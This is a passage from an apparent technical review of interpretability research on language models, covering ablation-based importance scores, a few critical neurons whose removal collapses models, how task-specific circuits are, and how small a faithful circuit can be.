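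Shapley values are a more general approach. *Conditional Co-Ablation* mentions an earlier method that applies them to neurons. A component's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the possible orders of adding components to an empty network. In the example with the head and its backup, whichever is added first contributes 3 and the other contributes 1, so each scores 2. Unlike the noising scores, these scores add up to the full output of 4. But computing them exactly requires testing every subset of components, so in practice researchers have to sample. The head and the backup also still get equal scores, although the head supplies three times as much in the intact network.

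## Critical components that serve every task

Redundancy can lower the score of a component that contributes to a task. A component can also score high without doing anything specific to the task, because a high score shows only that the network needs the component for that task. For example, removing the first MLP block of GPT-2 small ruins factual recall, but it would also ruin most of what the model does.

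Suppose a network handles two tasks, A and B. A component called the reader writes +1 on clean prompts and −1 on corrupted ones. Each task has its own component that copies the reader's value as the answer. Another component, the gain, writes 3 on every prompt. The logit difference is the answer times the gain, so it is 3 on clean prompts and −3 on corrupted ones. The table shows how much each intervention lowers the logit difference on clean prompts.

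| Component | Zeroed, task A | Patched from a corrupted prompt, task A | Zeroed, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Reader | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Task A's own component | 3 | 6 | 0 |

Zeroing gives the gain, the reader and task A's own component the same score on task A. Patching excludes the gain, which is the same on both prompts, but it can't distinguish the reader from A's own component. To do that, a researcher has to test a second task. This tests specificity, the degree to which ablating a task's circuit harms that task more than others.

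### Neurons whose removal destroys language ability

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of neurons that a language model can't do without. They added strong noise to the embeddings of one 30-token passage, 100 times over, and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. Then they zeroed neurons in that order until the model's perplexity on the passage had risen at least tenfold. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that the model is choosing between, so lower is better.)

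Between 3 and 45 neurons were enough in each of 21 models, which had between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters. Zeroing three neurons raised the perplexity of Gemma-7B on Wikipedia text from 10 to about $6 \times 10^{21}$, and that of Qwen2.5-72B from 10 to 22,400. (The abstract attaches an increase of "up to 20 orders of magnitude" to the 72-billion-parameter model, but in the results it belongs to Gemma-7B.)

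Three models of about 70 billion parameters then scored zero on seven benchmarks, from coding to factual questions. Llama-3.3-70B answered "What is the capital of France?" with a row of backslashes. Guessing would score above zero on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, but the models scored zero because the test accepted only answers in one exact wording. The benchmark results therefore show that the models stopped producing sentences, but not that a few neurons held the knowledge or did the reasoning.

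The critical neurons are mostly in the MLP down projections of the first and last few layers. A down projection is the matrix that maps a block's hidden neurons to the vector the block adds to the residual stream, and a "neuron" here seems to be one coordinate of that vector. The paper reports that a few neurons per hundred million are critical, but this share depends heavily on what counts as a neuron. The paper's figures imply about 125 million neurons in Llama 3.2 3B, whereas Li and Subramani count 229,376 hidden MLP neurons in the same architecture.

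Qin and colleagues ran controls on three of the smaller models, zeroing neurons in the attention layers and in the other two MLP projections, which feed the hidden neurons. The next table gives the perplexities.

| Neurons zeroed | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 18 | 13 |
| The 3 or 4 critical ones | 1,730,000 | 1,590,000 | 387,000 |
| 1,000 random, up projection | 21 | 113 | 25 |
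| 1,000 top-ranked, other MLP projections | 43 | 307 | 498 |
| 1,000 random, attention | 28 | 28 | 14 |
| 1,000 top-ranked, attention | 109 | 24 | 15 |

The contrast is too large to be explained by general damage from removing a few units. Still, 307 and 498 are increases of 17 and 37 times, which would count as a collapse under the paper's own tenfold rule. Qwen2.5-32B is listed as collapsed after losing 45 neurons, with an increase of 14 times. Under a hundredfold rule, it would have had to lose more than 1,000. The controls also vary the type of component but not its depth. Nobody removed equal numbers of down-projection neurons from the middle layers for comparison, so the claim about outer layers rests on where the search found critical neurons.

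Llama 3.2 1B has four critical neurons. Zeroing any one of them leaves its perplexity below 19, and zeroing any three leaves it below 25, but zeroing all four raises it to 1.6 million. Any one of the four is therefore nearly enough to keep perplexity low, so scores for single neurons would have missed them. The same kind of redundancy hides interchangeable heads.

### What the critical neurons might do

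One experiment gives a hint. In Llama-3.3-70B, Qin and colleagues multiplied the outputs of the seven critical neurons by different factors:

| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 26 |

Reversing the sign of the neurons' outputs does far less harm than removing them. If the neurons carried information about the prompt in the usual way, with opposite signs meaning different things, reversal should be at least as harmful as removal. The network seems to depend more on having large values at these coordinates than on what those values encode.

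Normalisation could explain this, though that is a guess. If one very large coordinate vanishes, the residual stream vector gets shorter and normalisation scales everything else up. Reversing the coordinate's sign would change the length much less, because the length depends on squares. The paper reports that zeroing the critical neurons changed the normalisation values by exactly zero in every layer, which seems to contradict this explanation. But an exact zero is hard to reconcile with an intervention that wrecks the output, unless the paper measured the fixed normalisation weights.

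Such neurons would correspond to the gain in the toy network. In one 70-billion-parameter model, the search also found the same three neurons for 16 passages in five languages, which is consistent with a role that doesn't depend on the prompt. Mean ablation could test this because it preserves a constant output, but Qin and colleagues only scaled the neurons or set them to zero.

### The same collapse in vision-language models

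*Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) repeated the search in two models that describe images. To make LLaVA-1.5-7b fail, it was enough to zero four down-projection neurons, two in layer 1 and two in layer 30 (of 32 layers, counting from zero). The search found the same four neurons for all ten types of object, and zeroing them made the model fail on plain text too. Zeroing four random neurons had almost no effect.

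Damage to the vision encoder had a quite different effect. When LLaVA lost 17–30% of the neurons there, it no longer described the right object, but its perplexity rose at most about fourfold, so it could still produce language. A researcher who measured only whether the description was correct would have scored both kinds of neuron as critical.

The other model, InstructBLIP, took between 1,000 and 14,400 down-projection neurons to collapse, depending on the object. Lu and colleagues conclude that it is more robust than LLaVA, but they ranked the two models' neurons differently, using the size of the activation alone for LLaVA and multiplying it by the gradient for InstructBLIP. Ranking by size is good at finding a few coordinates with huge values, while the gradient can be close to zero even for an important neuron. InstructBLIP may therefore also have a handful of critical neurons that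 the search ranked too low. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their sets need not be minimal.

### General machinery inside one prediction

Shared and task-specific parts can lie on the same path. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) splits every weight matrix of a small four-layer language model into a sum of simple matrices called subcomponents, trained so that the model needs only a few of them on any given input.

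On *The princess lost her crown*, the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". The graph for this prediction has 150 subcomponents. One of them, in the output matrix of the layer 3 attention, carries the information that the person is female, and removing it changes the top prediction to "his". It gets this information from "princess" because the attention layer attends to the previous token. The key subcomponent responsible for this attention matters on almost every token of any text, so it is part of a general mechanism for attending to the previous token. The prediction uses both subcomponents, but only the first is related to gender.

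The graph for *The prince lost his crown* supports this division. It contains 95 of the 150 subcomponents at the same token positions, but not the ones that represent female gender.

Bushnaq and colleagues also found a graph of six subcomponents that gives "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's. The key subcomponent isn't among the six. With the keys and queries switched off, attention presumably spreads evenly over the few earlier tokens, which still brings in some information from "princess". But when they restored the excluded subcomponents in the most harmful combination they could find, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search for the smallest sufficient set can therefore leave out general machinery that the model uses all the time, whereas a search for critical parts can return little besides that machinery.

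The model's predictions after a removal also help distinguish the two kinds. Given *< u , v*, the model correctly predicts ">" with probability 0.547. Removing the graph's layer 2 attention outputs at "v" lowers this to 0.02, while ")" rises from 0.08 to 0.28 and "]" from 0.02 to 0.08. The model still predicts a closing bracket, so these subcomponents mainly supply the type of bracket. Removing the layer 1 attention outputs lowers the probability of ">" to 0.015, but the top prediction becomes the end-of-document marker, at 0.056. This looks like a more general failure, although a single prompt is weak evidence.

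### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani ran the most systematic test of whether circuits are specific to their tasks. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic ("true and (false or true)"), IOI, CopyColors (multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects), and the easy and hard halves of ARC (school science questions). They tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, an instruction-tuned version of each, and Qwen3 4B. For every model and task, they found circuits using 1,000 prompts and measured accuracy on 200 others.

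Unless stated otherwise, a task's circuit $S$ contains the units that rank in the top tenth on at least half of the prompts. With $C_i$ for the top tenth on prompt $i$, reuse is the average share of a prompt's own circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

A tenth of Llama 3.2 3B's components is 70, so a reuse of 88.6% means that about 62 of a prompt's top 70 also belong to the task's circuit. If each prompt's top tenth were chosen at random, hardly any component would pass the threshold and reuse would be close to zero.

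To measure necessity, they zeroed the whole circuit and compared the accuracy with that after zeroing a control set $S_c$. They drew the control at random from outside the circuit, with the same number of units of each type. With $\text{acc}(X)$ for the accuracy after zeroing the set $X$,

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(S_c) - \text{acc}(S)}{\text{acc}(\varnothing)}$$

If the full model scores 80%, the control leaves 70% and the circuit leaves 30%, the necessity is 0.5.

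The specificity gap compares circuits for different tasks. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the accuracy that task A loses when the experimenter zeroes task B's circuit. With six tasks,

$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 50, 55, 60, 65 and 65 points, the average for the other five is 59 and the gap is 1 point. The addition circuit is then important for addition but not specific to it.

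| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |
| The same gap with mean ablation | 1.6 | 6.9 | 36.1 | 30.7 |

Component circuits recur from prompt to prompt, but zeroing another task's circuit hurts a task nearly as much as zeroing its own. With neuron circuits, zeroing a task's own circuit hurts it far more than zeroing another task's, but hardly any neurons recur. Both scoring methods give this contrast, even though the circuits they produce are rather different. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of features, which are units that a separate network learns from the activations, behaved much like neuron circuits.

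Neuron circuits are only relatively specific to their tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, zeroing a task's own neuron circuit eliminated all accuracy on addition and reduced accuracy on CopyColors and the two ARC tasks by 55–72%. Zeroing the circuits of other tasks still reduced accuracy on these four tasks by 26–31%.

Li and Subramani's mean ablation used averages over corrupted prompts for the task being tested, so it preserved anything a component writes on every such prompt. Under this ablation, the component circuits were about as necessary as before (0.59 instead of 0.56 for EAP-IG) and just as unspecific. The shared components therefore resemble the reader in the toy network more than the gain, because they carry something that depends on the prompt and that many tasks need.

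### How much the component result depends on MLP blocks

The 0.7-point gap is less surprising given what the circuits contain. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuit for addition consists only of 24 of them. The addition circuit in Llama 3.2 3B includes all 28 of the model's MLP blocks. Zeroing nearly every MLP block would probably ruin any task, and if zeroing either of two circuits reduces accuracy to its minimum, the gap between them must be close to zero.

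The addition circuit includes 24 of Gemma's 26 MLP blocks, which leaves only two for the control. No control can therefore match the circuit's number of MLP blocks, and part of the difference between circuit and control in the necessity figures may come from the type of component.

RelP selects fewer MLP blocks, at least in Gemma. Its component circuits have gaps of 13 and 14 points in the two Gemma models, and between −1 and 1 in the other three models. But their necessity averages only 0.11 over all five models, so removing most of them does little more damage than removing a random set. Few component circuits in this study are both clearly necessary and clearly specific.

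### Addition, IOI and Boolean logic

Addition is the main exception. For each pair of tasks, Li and Subramani kept only the components that ranked in the top tenth on every prompt for a task, then separately zeroed those shared by both tasks and those exclusive to one. On every task except addition, zeroing the shared components did the most damage, and zeroing the exclusive ones hurt other tasks about as much as their own. Zeroing the components exclusive to addition removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. In most models, the addition circuit was also specific when it contained only the top 1% of components. Heads and MLP blocks can therefore yield a specific circuit for some tasks.

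IOI is an exception among the neuron circuits, since zeroing its circuit leaves IOI accuracy unchanged. Results from feature circuits in Gemma 2 2B suggest why. Zeroing the 256 features that recur across IOI prompts left accuracy at 100%, but zeroing each prompt's top tenth of features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20 nats, cutting its probability by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence frame, while the features that select the name change with the prompt. A circuit limited to units shared by most prompts can therefore omit the ones that select the name.

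Necessity is low for Boolean logic because the task has only two possible answers and some of the models barely beat chance before ablation, so ablation can't reduce accuracy much.

### An attention sink in all six circuits

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belong to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen are MLP blocks and three are attention heads. Li and Subramani recorded where the three heads attend from the last token, on 16 prompts per task:

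| Head | Beginning-of-text token | Body of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 4.10 | 76% | 10% |
| 9.21 | 42% | 39% |
| 15.18 | 14% | 74% |

Head 4.10 is an attention sink, a head that sends most of its attention to the first token whatever the text. The first token is the same in every prompt, so most of what this head reads can't help choose between answers. Head 15.18 attends to relevant words, which differ by task: the digits in addition, the truth values in Boolean logic and the names in IOI. It seems to pick out the important words for whatever comes next.

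The label "attention sink" doesn't fully explain why head 4.10 is in the circuits. EAP-IG scores only what differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. What the head copies from the first token is the same in both, except for changes in how strongly it attends to that token. Its high score must therefore come from the part of its output that does change, perhaps from the 10% of its attention on the prompt itself. Removing each part of the output separately would show which part the tasks need.

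### Statistical tests of circuits

Claudia Shi and colleagues proposed formal tests for circuits in 2024. Li and Subramani describe them as statistical tests of necessity, sufficiency and minimality (a minimal circuit has no superfluous parts).

The toy network's circuit for task A has all three properties. It consists of the gain, the reader and A's own component, fails if any of them is missing, and needs nothing else. The gain and the reader serve task B just as well. None of the three properties involves a second task, which is why Li and Subramani also want consistency across prompts and specificity across tasks.

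### Two readings of overlap

According to Li and Subramani, earlier researchers interpreted components shared between circuits as a sign that the tasks share an algorithm. Jack Merullo and colleagues reported in 2024 that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Medium shares 78% of its attention heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. Other groups found shared components in circuits for continuing sequences and for editing strings.

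The 78% is hard to interpret without knowing how much the circuits for unrelated tasks overlap. If the two circuits are equally large and share 78% of their heads, their Jaccard overlap is 0.64. Li and Subramani found an overlap nearly as high, 0.56, between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks, including pairs as unlike as addition and science questions. The models and methods differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but circuits can clearly overlap heavily even when their tasks have no obvious common algorithm.

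The overlap may reflect efficient reuse. Training may favour general operations, such as finding a relevant earlier word, that a network can apply in new contexts. If so, the shared components are worth studying in their own right. Alternatively, heads and MLP blocks may be too coarse to separate the tasks. An MLP block in these models has thousands of neurons, so two tasks can use the same block and have nothing in common inside it.

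Comparing neuron circuits can help decide between the two readings, because tasks that share an operation should share some of the neurons that perform it. The two ARC tasks have a neuron overlap between 0.35 and 0.56. For all other pairs, the overlap is at most 0.19 and usually near zero, which favours the view that the units are too coarse. However, a block could use different neurons to apply the same kind of operation to numbers and to names, so low overlap does not rule out real reuse.

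Reuse across prompts does not prove a learned mechanism either. Li and Subramani tracked the components that recur on at least 95% of a task's prompts in OLMo-2-1B. These components made up the largest share of each prompt's circuit, 44–67%, within the first 32 billion of about 4 trillion training tokens, when the model was still near chance on addition, CopyColors and ARC.

Low overlap between neuron circuits also doesn't rule out neurons that every task needs. One study found that Llama 3.2 3B Instruct's neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlap, yet Qin and colleagues destroyed the same model's language ability by zeroing four neurons. This is partly because the two studies seem to define neurons differently, one as the inputs of the down projection and the other as its outputs. The scoring method also matters, since EAP-IG would miss any critical neuron that writes the same value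 on every prompt.

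## How small a faithful circuit is

In most of the studies so far, the experimenters set a circuit's size by choosing a cut-off, such as the top tenth of components. To find out how small a circuit can be, a researcher can add components gradually and measure how closely the circuit matches the full model at each size. This gives a curve of faithfulness, or of error, against size, and the claim that the high-scoring components suffice is about one point on that curve.

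### One task at five targets

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) measured such curves for IOI in two versions of GPT-2 small. Both had further training on the same billion tokens of web text. For one, half of the loss came from text whose embeddings had been altered slightly to make prediction harder, a technique called adversarial training. Both versions still picked the right name on more than 99% of prompts. The table shows how many of the 32,491 edges each version needed when edges were chosen by EAP-IG score.

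| Faithfulness | 70% | 80% | 85% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 512 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 16,000 |
| Adversarial training | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |

The ordinary model's circuit contains 1.6% of the edges at the lowest target and 49% at the highest. These are the first sizes tested that reached each target, so the true figure for 95% is between 8,000 and 16,000 edges. Which model looks sparser also depends on the target. The ordinary model needs fewer edges than the other model at 70%, but eight times as many at 95%.

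The ordinary model has the larger area under the faithfulness curve, 0.87 compared with 0.60. Elimadi presumably used a logarithmic size axis, because the other model passes 95% with 2,000 edges and should have an area of about 0.9 or more on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis, the range from 64 to 512 edges counts as much as the range from 4,000 to 32,000.

Faithfulness percentages depend on which logit difference counts as 0%. Elimadi's corrupted prompts swap the two names, so a faithfulness of 0% means a strong preference for the wrong name. If the logit difference is 4 on clean prompts and −4 on corrupted ones, a circuit with 85% faithfulness has a logit difference of 2.8, only 70% of the model's. The hand-made IOI circuit's 87% was a share of the model's logit difference, and would be over 93% on this scale.

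*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports the smallest circuit that reaches 85%. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) instead fixes the size at 5% of the edges and reports faithfulness. One of its IOI circuits in GPT-2 scored 0.07 on the type of sentence used to find it, whereas Elimadi's models passed 85% with 3% of the edges. The two studies used different prompts and may have scored edges differently, so neither size depends on the task alone.

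A circuit can also pass on one metric and fail on another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) distinguishes soft faithfulness, the circuit's score divided by the model's, from hard faithfulness, which measures whether both predict the same token. Suppose the model and the circuit both put 80% probability on valid years for a Greater-Than prompt, but the model's most likely token is 43 and the circuit's is 50. Soft faithfulness is then 1, while hard faithfulness is 0.

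The share of edges kept is particularly misleading when comparing models of different sizes. The copying circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues kept 29–32% of the edges in the smallest Pythia model and 2.5–3.2% in the largest. But by their count the smallest model has about 1,300 edges and the largest has 80,581, so the number kept rose from about 400 to between 2,000 and 2,600. The larger circuits also matched their model less closely, with a KL divergence of 0.51–0.65, compared with 0.23–0.27 for the smaller ones.

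### Total variation distance and density

Measuring a whole curve avoids having to pick one target, but it still requires a metric. Kervadec and colleagues use the error $\epsilon$ defined in the first section, the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. It equals the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. They prefer it to KL divergence because KL divergence has no upper limit and very unlikely tokens can dominate it.

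For example, the full model and a subgraph might complete *The cat sat on the* like this:

| Next word | Full model | Subgraph | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| floor | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| sofa | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| the | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The differences add up to 0.6, and the distance is half of that, 0.3. The subgraph has the same top prediction as the full model, but 30% of its probability would have to move to match the full model's distribution.

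To estimate computation density, the area under the curve of this error against size, researchers measure the error at a few sizes $s_0 < s_1 < \dots < s_K$ and join the points with straight lines:

$$\rho \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(s_k - s_{k-1})\big[\epsilon(s_k) + \epsilon(s_{k-1})\big]$$

Suppose the error is 1 with up to 0.01% of the edges, 0.8 with 0.1%, 0.5 with 1%, 0.2 with 10% and 0 with all of them. The density is then about 0.13. Circuits with more than 10% of the edges contribute 0.09 of that, and those with less than 1% contribute less than 0.01.

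On a logarithmic axis each tenfold step has equal weight, so the density of the same curve is the average of 0.9, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.1, which is 0.5. A network whose error falls linearly as the circuit grows has a density of 0.5 on a linear axis and about 0.89 on this logarithmic axis. So a density of 0.5 can describe a sparse or a dense network, depending on the axis.

The text of *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* defines density with the logarithm of the size, but the formula next to it uses the size itself, so the meaning of the published numbers depends on which definition the paper used.

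### Two studies with opposite verdicts

*Sparse or Dense?*, from January 2026, and *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, from May, share four authors. Both use about 5,000 Wikipedia passages and find a subgraph, which they call a trace, for each prediction. They rank edges by the size of the vector each one carries, as in the activation-size scores described earlier, and set all edges outside the trace to zero.

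In January, Kervadec and colleagues found that the error fell roughly linearly as the trace grew, and concluded that computation is generally dense. In May, *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* reported "pervasive sparsity". About 0.1% of the edges recovered the most likely token, and about 1% recovered the top 40–60% of the probability mass. The number of edges needed grew exponentially with the share of the mass recovered.

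Several things changed in between:

| | January | May |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 13, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters | 10, with about 7 to 15 billion |
| Average input | 20 words | 40 words |
| Edge score | Size of the vector | Size as a share of everything arriving at the same node |
| Search | Keep every connected edge above a threshold | Keep adding the best available edge until the budget runs out |
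| Sizes | Whatever 15 thresholds gave | 26 fixed sizes, from 0.001% to 80% |
| Size axis | Linear | Logarithmic |

The choice of models can't explain the contrast, because both studies include OLMo2-7B. In the January study, traces with 30% of that model's edges recovered at most the top 20% of the probability mass, which is enough for the most likely token but not much else.

Longer inputs probably explain only a small part of the difference between 30% and 1%. Nearly every edge links a pair of token positions through an attention head, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of edges. If a prediction needed the same number of edges at both lengths, 30% of the edges at the shorter length would be about 7.5% at the longer one, still far above the 1% that recovered more of the distribution in May.

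The search procedures would choose the same traces if they used the same scores. The best-first search takes every reachable edge above a given threshold before any edge below. Once it has taken them all, its trace is the one that the threshold rule gives, apart from ties. This new search lets the experimenter stop at any size, but it doesn't improve the ranking.

The plotting scale doesn't explain this either. If error falls linearly as edges are added, it is still about 0.99 with 1% of the edges, whether the axis is linear or logarithmic. More closely spaced thresholds could reveal a steep fall that the 15 missed, but they can't change the January result at 30%.

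That leaves the edge score as the most likely cause. Suppose an early-layer node receives two vectors, of sizes 3 and 1, and a late-layer node receives one vector of size 30, one of size 20 and ten of size 5. Ranking edges by raw size puts all twelve late edges ahead of the early node's main input. Ranking them by their share of the node's total input size puts that early input first, at 0.75, and the ten small late edges last, at 0.05 each. If vectors tend to be larger in late layers, raw scores would fill the trace with minor late edges and leave out early ones that everything else depends on.

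Normalising also favours MLP blocks. The node after an MLP block has only two incoming edges, so their scores average 0.5, while the node after an attention layer can have thousands of incoming edges whose scores sum to 1.

Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* compares its score with four alternatives and a random ranking, but not with the raw size used in January. The way the software removes edges also changed, so the code could have had an effect. Running both scores on OLMo2-7B with the same inputs would answer most of the question.

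A small trace that works shows that a small sufficient subgraph exists, at least for that metric and with zeros as the baseline, but a large trace that fails shows only that this ranking didn't produce one. If the May measurements are right, the January traces failed mostly because their edges were poorly chosen. The May traces are not optimal either, so their sizes are upper bounds on the size of the smallest faithful subgraph.

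The May traces are sparse for the most likely token but much less sparse for the rest of the distribution. Neither study supports the claim that a tiny subgraph reproduces a model's whole output.

### What 0.1% of the edges contains

For an input of 100 tokens and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* counts 5,022,103 edges. A trace with 0.1% of them has about 5,000 edges, and one with 1% has about 50,000. Even the smaller trace is far bigger than the IOI circuit, which has 26 heads, but the two are hard to compare because the trace's edges are specific to token positions.

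The total is large because it includes over five million attention edges, one for each head and pair of positions. There are only 3,101 MLP edges and 6,202 residual edges, which carry a position's vector forward unchanged. In Qwen3-14B, traces at the 0.1% level consisted of about 50% attention edges, 30% residual edges and 20% MLP edges. If the 5,000 edges in the example had the same mix, they would include about 1,000 MLP edges, nearly a third of all MLP edges, and about 2,500 attention edges, or roughly one in 2,000.

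A circuit with 0.1% of the graph's edges can therefore account for more than 0.1% of the model's computation, because an MLP edge stands for a whole MLP block running at one position, while an attention edge stands for what one head copies from one token to another. The circuit is extremely sparse only in its attention edges.

The small traces of different inputs also overlap. At 0.1%, the components in the traces of two random passages had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.5. In Qwen3-14B, a fifth of the components accounted for 80% of the edges in all traces of this size, and about 80% of the edges were in the early and early-middle layers. Many of these recurring components are probably general machinery of the kind discussed in the previous section.

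### Rare words and uncertain predictions

Density varies a good deal between inputs. In OLMo2-7B, a passage ending "dates back to the 17th century. Then" had a density of 0.8, plausibly because many words could follow "Then". The differences are partly shared between models, with the correlation between two models' densities on the same inputs averaging 0.48 in January and 0.52 in May.

Both studies found that density tended to be higher when the model was less certain of the next token, but the relationship is weak. The correlation between density and output entropy (how widely the probability is spread) averaged 0.22 in May. Density also tended to be higher when the model predicted rarer words, with correlations between density and word frequency from −0.22 to −0.45.

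To study the effect of context, Kervadec and colleagues had models continue 660 prompts by 30 tokens each. Density fell as the generated text grew longer in three of five models and changed little in the other two.

Both studies found the effects of uncertainty and word frequency despite using different edge scores, so these effects are better supported than either study's overall conclusion. Only the January study tested the effect of context. However, the effect of word frequency may not reflect how much computation the model uses. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* concludes that small traces encode superficial statistics such as word frequency. A trace that favoured common words regardless of the text would have a low error whenever the full model also predicted a common word. The model would then seem to need little computation for "the", even if it normally used much more to predict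 it.

The copying task of Bayat Makou and colleagues is a partial check, because the same rule applies to every word and circuit size did not differ significantly between the frequency bands.

### Circuits that pass an 80% test

In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) looked for several small circuits per task instead of one. They trained a small network to propose sets of components in Qwen3-1.7B, which has 448 heads and 28 MLP blocks. The network earned a reward for each set that passed a test, unless another passing set in the same batch was identical to it or contained within it.

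The tasks were multiple-choice exam questions in ten subjects. To test a circuit, the experimenters patched every component outside it with that component's activation on another question from the same subject. The circuit passed if its KL divergence from the full model was at most 20% of the divergence with every component patched. This baseline preserves much of what the questions have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a letter, so the circuit mainly has to supply what differs between them.

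The table shows the results for three subjects. No circuit in it could lose a single component and still pass.

| Subject | Circuits found | Median size | Components in at least one | Components in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 55 | 189 | 7 |
| B | 10 | 67 | 230 | 15 |
| C | 8 | 49 | 136 | 10 |

A typical circuit contains 10–14% of the 476 components, but the circuits for a subject together contain 29–48%. Someone who found only one of the 14 circuits for subject A might call the other 421 components unnecessary, although at least 120 of them belong to other circuits that work equally well.

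The sizes also depend heavily on the questions used. The search for each subject used 12 questions, on which the circuits closed at least 80% of the gap between patching everything and the full model. On 24 new questions, they closed only 38%. Circuits of the same size from most other methods closed at most 15%. A circuit that passed the test on any question in the subject might have to be much larger.

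### Whether the rest is idle

Tsui and colleagues restored the activations of randomly chosen components outside a sufficient circuit. This would change nothing if those components were idle, but the enlarged circuit failed the sufficiency test in 83% of 630 trials in Qwen3-1.7B and in 56% of trials in the larger Qwen3-8B.

Part of the reason is that the original circuits only just pass, so a small disturbance can push them past the limit. In Qwen3-8B the failures stayed close to the limit. But in Qwen3-1.7B the match got worse as the experimenters added more components, so components outside the circuit do affect the output. Faithfulness can therefore fall as a circuit grows, before it recovers as the circuit approaches the full model, so a larger circuit that contains the smallest passing one may still fail.

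A size curve can't show by itself whether the rest of the network is idle. Compare three networks with twelve heads, measuring error as the missing share of the output:

| Network | Heads needed for zero error | Density |
|---|---|---|
| Each head writes 1, and the output is capped at 3 | 3 | 0.125 |
| Three heads write 1 and nine write nothing | 3 | 0.125 |
| Each head writes 0.25, with no cap | 12 | 0.5 |

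The two networks at the top have identical curves if the ranking puts working heads first, even though only one of them has idle heads. Density therefore doesn't distinguish redundant computation from economical computation, though it does distinguish both from the distributed computation in the network at the bottom.

Removing the sufficient set and keeping everything else distinguishes the two networks. The capped network still outputs 3 after losing any three of its heads, while the network with nine idle heads outputs 0. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* includes a test of this type, which zeroes the attention and MLP edges in the trace but keeps the residual edges. Removing traces with less than 0.01% of the edges did little harm, but the error quickly became very high above that size.

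The other 99.9% of the edges therefore can't replace a trace of 0.1%, which is evidence against a complete working duplicate elsewhere in the network. But these traces consist largely of early-layer edges, and removing them changes the input of nearly every later component. Later components outside the trace would then fail even if they normally contribute to the answer, so the test can't show that they contributed nothing before the removal.

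## Neurons, features and models trained to be sparse

The size of a circuit also depends on which parts of the network a researcher counts. An MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so a circuit can include most of a model's blocks but hardly any of its neurons.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, studied Pythia 1B, which has 16 layers. Each layer has 8 heads and an MLP block with 8,192 neurons, and the block writes a vector of 2,048 numbers to the residual stream. For this model, "10% of the units" can mean any of these:

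| Unit | Number in Pythia 1B | 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 144 | 14 |
| Coordinates of the MLP blocks' outputs | 32,768 | 3,277 |
| MLP neurons | 131,072 | 13,107 |

In a model with 144 components, a circuit of 14 MLP blocks has a tenth of the components but 87.5% of the neurons. Yao's group found a circuit for subject–verb agreement with one head and 18 neurons, which are 0.014% of the model's neurons. Those neurons lie in up to 12 MLP blocks, so the circuit could include 13 of the 144 components, or 9%, if each block is counted whole.

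### More features than dimensions

Neurons may not be the right unit either. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues explored the idea that a network can represent more features than it has dimensions, where a feature is a property of the text such as a noun being plural. This arrangement is superposition. Suppose three features share two coordinates:

| Feature | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
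|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A later neuron can detect B by projecting the vector onto B's direction. The result is 1 if only B is present and −0.5 if only A or only C is present, so a neuron that outputs zero for negative inputs responds only to B. If B and C occur together, their vectors add to (−1, 0) and the projection falls to 0.5. The scheme therefore works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

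A computation that depends only on B uses one of the three features but both coordinates. Zeroing the second coordinate leaves A intact but makes B and C indistinguishable, so that coordinate's importance score reflects both B and C. Neurons can likewise have several roles, and one that scores high on one task may do something unrelated on another.

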